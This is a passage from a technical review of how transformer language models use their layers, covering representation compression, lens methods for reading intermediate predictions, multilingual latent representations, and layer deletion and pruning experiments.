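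In other models the share stayed high, at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and roughly 90% in the Pythia models, which supply much of the evidence for the valley. Ordinary tokens in those models may still not be compressed, because massive activations can also occur at other positions, such as punctuation. A further test on Qwen models supports this reading. Delisle and Tan examined published sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a few learned features, and measured their error overall and outside the top direction, each as a fraction of the corresponding variance. The error outside the top direction was about 90 to 220 times the overall error, but the two were nearly equal once the 0.8% or so of activations with the largest norms were dropped. Researchers testing whether ordinary tokens are compressed should therefore drop every token with an extreme norm, wherever it is in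 the text.

These results don't rule out a shallower valley among the remaining tokens. Even if the top direction holds only 3% of the variance, the rest may be spread unevenly across the other directions. The measurements that exclude the first token also cover only one layer per model.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated a related quantity, intrinsic dimension, at every layer of five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the layers where the entropy studies found a dip. Each estimate used 10,000 vectors, one from the last token of each 20-token passage, so the estimates excluded BOS.

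Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways points can vary locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. The estimate uses distances to neighbours. On a line, a point's 20th-nearest neighbour is typically about twice as far away as its 10th-nearest. In ten dimensions, the 20th is only about 7% farther away than the 10th, because volume grows much faster with distance. The closer the ratio of these two distances is to 1, the higher the estimated dimension.

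In four of the five models, including Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly come back down by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT 6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Even at the peak, the dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. The peak largely disappeared when the team shuffled the words, and untrained models didn't have one, so it seems to reflect learned processing of language. Probes for syntax and meaning also began to work at roughly the same depth as the peak.

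In Llama 3 8B, the same middle layers look almost one-dimensional by matrix entropy and unusually high-dimensional by the measure Cheng and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because matrix entropy describes the tokens within one text and is very sensitive to vector length, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts. Their comparison is more relevant to a researcher who wants to tell texts apart, and it gives no sign that the middle layers make the representations of different texts more alike.

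### Why studies disagree about the best layer

Skean and colleagues recommend intermediate layers, but a language model makes its predictions from the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared layers for both uses in the same models. They trained a linear probe at each layer to answer multiple-choice questions, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% depth. With the logit lens, accuracy on the same questions stayed nearly flat in the larger models until 40 to 60% depth, then rose sharply. Next-token prediction on Wikipedia text improved all the way through. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell from above 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

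These results come from reading the same vectors in different ways. A probe learns how to extract an answer from each layer separately, so it succeeds as soon as the information is available in a simple form. The output step is fitted to the format of the last layer, so it can't use the information until the model has finished converting it into a prediction. Which layer is best therefore depends on who or what will read it.

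The team also argues that compression makes the middle layers good for embeddings because it removes irrelevant detail. That is hard to reconcile with the cause they identify. An embedding usually comes from the last token, which the length of the BOS vector doesn't affect directly, or from an average over all tokens. In a decoder, BOS can attend only to itself, so it adds the same vector to every average, apart from a factor that depends on the text's length, and a large constant can't help a classifier tell two texts apart.

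The middle layers also do well in models without a deep valley. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers outperform the last one in BERT and Mamba. Earlier work on code models, reviewed in *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023), hints at a similar pattern. In models such as CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on source code, the middle layers represented a program's syntax tree best.

In a few cases the recommended layers are those where the vectors are most spread out. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) examined Evo, a model of DNA sequences, and found a massive activation and a sharp compression at layer 11. The number of directions in use peaked at layers 9 and 10, and the paper recommends layer 10 for embeddings, just before the compression. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra,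 Gumber and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It found that the spread over directions peaked in the middle layers, and its method also selected layers from the middle. They agree partly because the method favors an even spread.

A simpler explanation for the middle-layer advantage is that the last layers lose general information about the text as they specialize in predicting the next token. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) is consistent with this. The study used each layer's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to language. Across layers, the accuracy of these predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with intrinsic dimension. Layers after the peak in intrinsic dimension became more specialized in predicting the next token.

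### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine the compression and the changes they found in attention in a three-phase account called Mix-Compress-Refine. The early layers mix information between tokens. From about 20% to 85% depth, the massive activation compresses the representations while attention sinks limit further mixing. In the last layers, the representations spread out again and the model refines its prediction.

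The re-expansion in the last phase follows from the same arithmetic as the compression. The BOS norm levels off or falls, while the norms of the other tokens grow, beginning at 40 to 60% depth. In the earlier example, if the 100 ordinary tokens grow from norm 1 to norm 10 and BOS stays at 100, then M and R are both 10,000. The share of the total that the theorem guarantees to the top direction then falls from 99% to half. Delisle and Tan saw this kind of change in Pythia 1.4B, where the top direction held 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer.

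The account holds up well as a description of when massive activations come and go. The authors found the pattern in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, although they tested the largest ones on a single prompt. The account is much less secure as an explanation of what the layers do. It sets the phase boundaries by the massive activation, which appears in the first layer of Llama 3 8B and so leaves almost no mixing phase. The most important change for prediction, when answers start to become readable by the output step, happens inside the second phase. Tan and colleagues' tracing of wrong answers also suggested that a few heads may still move a lot of information while most attend to BOS.

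The compression phase also doesn't seem to be necessary, at least in models of about 450 million parameters. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained models of this size with and without gated attention, in which a learned gate can turn down a head's output. The standard model went through the three phases. The gated model had no clear valley, and its average attention to the first token was 0.9% instead of 26%. It still predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79. Su suggests that the gates filter out irrelevant context instead.

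Changing layer widths can also remove this collapse. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), the standard model's normalised entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers. A model with narrower middle layers used its fewer dimensions more evenly and avoided the collapse.

### Other ways to test the pattern

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for compression in what each layer does to its input, instead of in the vectors themselves. They ran 2,000 text sequences through a model, found the matrix that best maps the vectors at one layer to those at the next, and counted how many of its singular values were large relative to the largest one. A low count means the layer's linear effect is concentrated in few directions. In GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the count was 728 at layer 2, dropped to 323 at layer 3, and climbed steadily to 756 at layer 11. In small Llama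 and DeepSeek models, the count also fell and then rose, while in RoBERTa, a bidirectional model similar to BERT, it stayed high throughout.

This is partly independent evidence that decoders have a low point between their early and late layers. Fu and colleagues took their vectors after normalisation, so the length of the BOS vector should matter much less than it does for matrix entropy. But a linear fit misses a layer's nonlinear effects, and the part it missed was largest in GPT-2's last layers. When the team repeated the analysis with a method that can capture nonlinear effects, the count stayed high at every depth and the low point disappeared. Their labels for GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4, come from earlier literature, not from these measurements.

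Vision models help test whether the entropy valley comes from predicting tokens in order. Skean and colleagues compared five vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Four of them don't predict patches in order, and their accuracy on image classification kept rising towards the last layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts each patch from the previous ones, as a language model does with words. Its entropy dipped in the middle layers, where its accuracy also peaked. The team concludes that training a model to predict tokens in order causes the valley.

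One such model is weak evidence for a general cause, and a later measurement on one of the other four models complicates that explanation. Delisle and Tan found that 96% of the variance lay along a single direction in a mid-depth layer of DINOv2, which doesn't predict patches in order. The share fell to about 4% when the model had registers, which are extra tokens that carry no part of the image and can hold the massive activations that patches would otherwise hold. One direction can therefore dominate in the same way even in a model that wasn't trained to predict what comes next.

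## Reading the model's prediction at every layer

Entropy and dimension describe how a layer's vectors spread out, but not what they represent. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, turns a vector into words. Newer lenses correct some of its faults, but they can give quite different readings of the same layer.

### The logit lens

If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l and W is the unembedding matrix, the lens is:

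logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W Norm(hₗ))

This is the model's own output step, applied as if the remaining layers wrote nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2 7B. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is "花", meaning "flower". At the last token of prompts like this one, the lens typically shows three stages:

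1. In the first half of the layers, the probabilities are spread almost evenly. Their entropy is about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
2. After the midpoint, the English word "flower" comes out on top.
3. In the last few layers, "花" overtakes it.

Some predictions settle much earlier than others. In a 12-layer model that *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined, "Lincoln" was the top token after "Abraham" from the first layer. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" became the top token only at the last layer.

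A readout doesn't show which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token, and may rely on information that never appears as the top token. So we can't determine from the lens alone whether Llama 2 needs "flower" to produce "花".

### Why early layers are hard to read

Intermediate layers don't have to use the same coordinates as the output. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation before using them. It would make the same predictions, but the lens would return nonsense. According to *interpreting GPT*, two things discourage this: layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same by default, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

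The stream's coordinates still change between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that correlations between the stream's dimensions change more the further apart two layers are, often with a sharp change at the last layer. The logit lens also sets the remaining writes to zero, which causes a second problem if later layers add roughly the same vector to every text. The model can come to depend on that vector, but the lens leaves it out.

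In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. Its predictions at most layers, averaged over many texts, also differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, because it consistently favoured some tokens over others. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.007 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token.

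Some new architectures don't fit the formula. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel parts of the stream, so a lens first needs a rule for combining them.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each layer's vectors into the output's coordinates first:

tuned lens(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ and bias vector bₗ. Aₗ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Training then adjusts Aₗ and bₗ, but not the model, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another.

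*Darkness Visible* compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

With the tuned lens, the correct token was the top prediction in at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but in the last layer for only 39%. So about 8% of tokens were predicted correctly at an earlier layer but not at the last.

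The improvement doesn't carry over to every kind of input. In *LatentLens* (2026), which studied language models that take in images, the tuned lens made image tokens slightly more interpretable in one of four models and less interpretable in the other three.

A common objection is that a trained map can supply information that the layer doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues answer that they train their map to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training doesn't reward it for adding information the model lacks. They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

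This answers only part of the objection. The map can't easily add facts that the model lacks, but it can learn to predict what later layers will compute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, while the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red" in later layers.

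In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's learned matrix Aₗ did almost nothing. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from its learned bias bₗ, which is the same for every text.

### Do early layers guess common words?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. They conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses and later layers refine them using the context.

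In early layers, the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first, whereas the tuned lens mostly ranks common ones first. Gupta and colleagues attribute the logit lens result to its failure to decode those layers, which is reasonable given its record. But the tuned lens could favor common tokens even if it extracted no information from those layers. If a lens had to give the same output for every text, the average of the model's final predictions would minimize the average KL divergence, and the top token of that average would be a common one.

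The team checked the lens for bias in several ways. At early layers, the average probability the lens gave each token matched the model's final average, but a lens that always output that average, whatever the text, would match it too. The team also argues that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer. That doesn't follow, because a lens needs to fall back on the average only at layers where it can't extract a better prediction.

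Their last test is stronger. They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. But a bias that raises other common words might raise "the" too. The top token also varied between texts, so the bias can't explain everything. Replacing Aₗhₗ with its average over many texts would show how much of the effect remains without information about the particular text. Until someone runs that test, we can't rule out that the early "guesses" come partly from the lens.

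This problem affects results about rarer words less. When Pythia 6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of 32, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is much easier to predict once the model has produced "New York".

The team also has causal evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the stream from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late layer. In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above other tokens. The layers didn't match in Llama 3 8B, partly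 because "neutral", which wasn't an option, also ranked highly.

### A lens for intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read concepts that a model uses on the way to an answer. Their Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with an average of derivatives:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W Norm(Jₗhₗ))

Each derivative is a matrix describing how a tiny change in the stream at layer l and token t affects the final stream at the same or a later token t′. The average covers token positions in 1,000 prompts. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

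*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited commentary, explains how taking a derivative differs from fitting a map. A fitted map captures whatever usually follows when the model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative is narrower and captures only what the model becomes more likely to output after a slight increase in the basketball direction.

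In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

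The team then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on every set, followed by the logit lens. The order was reversed for predicting the model's final output, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst. The tuned lens is therefore more useful for finding when the model settles on its answer, and the Jacobian lens for finding how it got there.

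All three lenses give noisy readings in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or the lens fails to find them. The lens also covers only single-token concepts. The review reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in open models, the lens favours features that persist across tokens and influence the output, so it may miss short-lived ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a variant of the lens that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each, because a single average can combine different uses of the same layer.

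### English in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues found intermediate predictions in English, such as "flower" between "fleur" and "花", in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The English words appeared both in translation and in filling gaps in sentences, and also when the output was German, French or Russian. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final Chinese word would hide the English one.

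Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts in a form partly separate from the words of any language. In their view, this form is closer to English, which makes up about 90% of the model's training text, than to other languages. They don't go as far as saying that the model translates its input into English, processes it, and translates the result back.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models determine the content of a sentence in a representation space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin sentences, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages.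 It appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

They also added vectors to the stream to push the models towards a topic. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. This suggests that the models' concepts are closer to English than to other languages, since otherwise the language of the vector shouldn't matter much.

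The readouts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a lens can only output vocabulary tokens. Even a concept not tied to any language would appear as a word in some language. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that English tokens may simply have longer unembedding vectors. Longer vectors give more extreme scores, which would rank English words first more often.

Interventions avoid some of these problems. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed "big" in English. Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "long" changed the Chinese answer from "大" (big) to "长" (long), so the direction that the lens labels "big" affects the Chinese output. That direction may not be specific to English, since Chinese and English words for the same thing may share most of their direction.

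Other evidence suggests that models can separate a concept from its language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes earlier patching experiments that changed one without changing the other. Schut and colleagues blended the residual streams for the same fact in two languages, and accuracy stayed roughly between the two languages' accuracies.

Intermediate predictions can be in languages other than English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes earlier work in which Swallow, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, defaulted to Japanese. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), 38.5% of an audio model's top readouts in the middle layers were Chinese, although the recordings and prompts were in English.

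Both sides agree that shared concepts lie nearer to English than to other languages. The evidence fits a shared space biased towards the main training languages better than it fits a separate step of translation into English. But training data doesn't explain every difference between models. Schut and colleagues note that French and German are well represented in the training data of both Mixtral and Llama 3.1, yet Mixtral went through English more often. They suggest model size may also matter.

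### Combining predictions from several layers

If later layers improve on earlier predictions, the change between them might help the model choose its next word. DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, scores each candidate token by how much its probability has grown:

score = log p(final) − log p(earlier)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". An earlier layer gives "Sydney" 30% and "Canberra" 5%, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary decoding would pick "Sydney", but DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability has grown eightfold, while that of "Sydney" has grown by half. DoLa considers only tokens that have a reasonably high probability at the last layer, because otherwise it would pick a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

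*Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (Luo and Specia, 2024) describes how DoLa chooses the earlier layer using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. DoLa relies on the logit lens, so it has the same faults. If the lens gives every token equal probability at the earlier layer, the subtraction changes nothing. But if the lens gives certain tokens too little probability, as it did in GPT-Neo, DoLa will wrongly favour them.

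Luo and Specia combine the predictions of the last k layers by taking a weighted sum of their logits. A small trained network sets the weights for each token, based on the residual stream just before those layers. They also train a separate normalisation step for each layer, so that the layer's output better fits the unembedding matrix.

Adding the method to DoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, raised the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B on seven sets of arithmetic problems only slightly, from 77.5% to 77.9%. Most of the weight went to the last one or two layers, and three or four layers worked best overall. Using more layers helped on easy questions but hurt on harder maths problems. This suggests that late layers have somewhat different strengths, but that the last layer already contains most of what the others could contribute.

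### Having the model describe an activation

A lens ranks single tokens, while Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses activation patching to get the model to describe a vector in words. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "king → king; 12 → 12; blue → blue; x →" and replaces the residual stream at "x" with the vector. If the model continues the pattern, it names whatever the vector represents. If the prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, the model may produce a description instead. The researcher has to choose which layer to copy the vector from and which layer to insert it into. Some newer methods train a model specifically to describe activations.

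*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models, checking whether each method could already find the model's answer. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. On the rest, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't, so the paper treats the lens as a conservative estimate.

But the vector may not have contained the extra answers, since the layers after the patch could have worked them out from other information in it. Inserting the vector at a later layer leaves fewer layers to do this. If the extra answers then disappear, the layers after the patch probably produced them, though the model may also be worse at using a vector inserted so late.

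## Removing, swapping and repeating layers

A lens shows what can be read from a layer's vectors, but not how much the model depends on that layer. A more direct test is to remove, move or repeat a layer in a trained model and compare the predictions with those of the unmodified model. Removing a single middle layer makes most models only slightly worse. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the middle layers all do similar work.

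### How the interventions work

Because every layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can feed any layer the output of any other without changing the weights. A toy model with two layers and single numbers in place of vectors shows what each intervention does. Layer 1 adds 1 to its input, and layer 2 adds the square of its input. The model's input is 1.

| Intervention | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
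| None | 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 2² | 6 |
| Delete layer 1 | 1 + 1² | 2 |
| Delete layer 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Swap the layers | 1 + 1² = 2, then 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Run both in parallel and average | (2 + 2) / 2 | 2 |
| Repeat layer 1 | 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, then 3 + 3² | 12 |

The swap changes the output because the amount layer 2 adds depends on what layer 1 has done. If layer 2 always added 5, either order would give 7.

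### Removing or swapping one layer

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Outside the first and last layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same for 72 to 95% of tokens.

Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, since it converts the embeddings into a form that later layers can use. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so a layer still contributes something useful when it runs one place out of order.

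These percentages are for single tokens, and small changes add up over a longer text. If changes to each token were independent, a model that keeps 95% of its top predictions would reproduce a 20-token continuation exactly only 36% of the time. Many changes are harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another, but changes in a calculation are less likely to be.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used this uneven sensitivity, together with other measurements on 16 models from five families, to propose four stages:

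1. **Detokenization.** The early layers join tokens into words and names. The evidence is the damage from removing the first layer and the local attention in early layers.
2. **Feature engineering.** The layers up to about the midpoint work out what the text means. The team trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions at these depths.
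3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons jointly turn these features into a prediction. "Prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, start to appear here and are most common at about 85% depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers rule out weak candidates. "Suppression neurons", which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons here.

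The team identified prediction and suppression neurons from their weights, which show how a neuron can affect the logits but not how often it does. The team then trained probes on the activations of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to detect whether the next token ended in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. This supports the idea of an ensemble, though the test covered only one suffix.

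The evidence for sharpening includes an experiment in which the team ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, as in 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain, and repeating blocks at 80 to 90% depth also improved benchmark scores. These results fit the fourth stage, but they would also fit any late layers that push the prediction further in its current direction.

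Another measurement suggests that layers are more interchangeable in some stages than in others. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the team compared MLP outputs before and after a swap. When an MLP in the second stage moved one place earlier, its output was more like that of the MLP it replaced than its own usual output. MLPs in the third stage produced much the same output in either position, and it had little in common with their neighbours' outputs.

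Lad and colleagues say that the stage boundaries are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. The stages also describe averages, so the model may process individual tokens differently.

### Rearranging many layers at once

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole stretches of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They widened the stretch step by step and measured the median score on several benchmarks. From least to most harmful, the interventions were:

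1. running the layers in parallel, averaging their outputs and feeding the average back in for several rounds
2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer

Removing the layers did more harm than reordering them. But the middle layers are clearly not duplicates of one another, because copies of the centre layer could not replace them. Sun and colleagues found that these copies pushed the residual stream away from the vectors the other layers normally work with.

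They suggest that several parallel rounds work better than one because some layers contribute only after others have written something. There is a simpler possibility. Each of the M parallel layers outputs the same input h plus its own write, so the average is:

h + [g₁(h) + … + g_M(h)] / M

Because the layers' writes are averaged, one pass through ten parallel layers adds only a tenth of their combined writes, and it takes about ten rounds to add the full amount. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as this explanation predicts. Adding the writes instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two explanations.

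Performance fell more on maths than on most other tasks. In one word problem, the model with parallel layers set up the calculation correctly but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Performance fell less on commonsense questions, perhaps because they involve fewer steps that must be done in order.

The results only partly carried over to other models. Llama 2 13B and 70B lost about as much performance as the 7B model when the team skipped the same share of layers. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

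### Choosing layers to prune

Layer pruning permanently removes layers a model can do without, so that it takes less compute to run. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though its maths got worse. Sun and colleagues describe Shortened LLaMA, whose pruned models remained worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining. Multiple-choice tests can therefore fail to measure some of what the removed layers did.

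Pruning methods often remove the layers whose output is most similar to their input. But each layer only adds a vector to the residual stream, which already holds the sum of earlier layers' vectors, so a layer's input and output can be similar even when the vector it adds is entirely new. If the added vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the residual stream after layer 19 and after layer 20 is √(19/20), or about 0.97.

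Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity to expect from this accumulation alone. Their "effective depth" measures how similar the streams at different layers are, from 1 if they are all equivalent to L, the number of layers, if they are all unrelated. If the layers' writes have nothing in common, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 however deep the model is. An effective depth below 2 therefore doesn't mean a model uses only two of its layers.

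Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored 20 to 44% below this reference, largely because different layers' writes were correlated. Real layers do repeat one another to some extent, but much less than the raw similarity suggests.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compared the similarity of consecutive layers' representations with the effect of removing those layers. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, removing the four consecutive layers with the most similar representations raised perplexity from 34.7 to 126.5. Removing the four with the least similar representations raised it to about 23,700. Similarity was a good guide to which layers to remove here, although removing even the most similar four nearly quadrupled perplexity.

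In Amber 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, similarity between layers was a misleading guide to which ones to remove. Removing the most similar pair, near the end of the model, raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair, near the start, raised it only to 26.9.

### What the second half of the layers does

Besides comparing the sizes of writes, which shrink sharply near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers use what earlier ones write. They ran a maths problem normally, ran it again without layer s, and compared each later layer's write in the two runs. If Δₗ is layer l's normal write and Δ′ₗ is its write without layer s, then:

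effect of s on l = ‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

An effect of 0 means layer l does exactly what it did before. The team took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's prediction. The late layers seem to make important contributions to the prediction that other layers don't build on.

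In a second version of the test, the team skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, layer 10 has 70 layers above it, while layer 70 has only ten. But this limit tightens gradually with depth, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop near the middle.

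The drop comes at about the depth where the logit lens starts to agree with the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction for the current token. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the same test on models trained on protein sequences and also found that skipping later layers had little effect on the rest of the computation. In the models that don't generate sequences in order, skipping some early layers also had little effect.

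### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved problems in steps, each building on the last, longer problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. If layer 10 had three times the effect of layer 30 and no other layer had any effect, the score would be (3 × 10 + 30) / 4, or 15.

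The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the depth at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. As a share of all layers, this depth was similar on commonsense questions, school maths and competition maths. It was no greater in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that these versions reason better because they use more text rather than because they do deeper computation on each token.

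However, the location of the switch depends heavily on how it is defined. In Qwen 2.5 32B on commonsense questions, the switch comes at 69% depth if it is defined as the point where writes stop erasing the residual stream and start strengthening it. If it is defined as the point where the logit lens prediction has moved halfway to the final prediction, it comes at 95%. The paper notes that its logit lens measures are somewhat unstable.

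Transformers can learn to use different depths for different steps of a calculation. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps used later layers. The effect was clearer when the models had to learn to predict only the answer, not the question too. Ordinary language models have to predict everything in their training text, which may take up layers that could otherwise work on the answer.

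### Distinct stages or repeated refinement

The four stages that Lad and colleagues describe imply that layers at different depths do different jobs. But Csordás and colleagues found that two Qwen models match at equal relative depth, which suggests that extra layers mostly do the same jobs in smaller steps.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways in which a model might use its depth:

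- In **compositional assembly**, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before.
- In **procedural assembly**, the layers follow a smooth path to the answer, and more layers mean smaller steps.
- In **ensemble averaging**, many layers make similar but noisy contributions, and their errors partly cancel.

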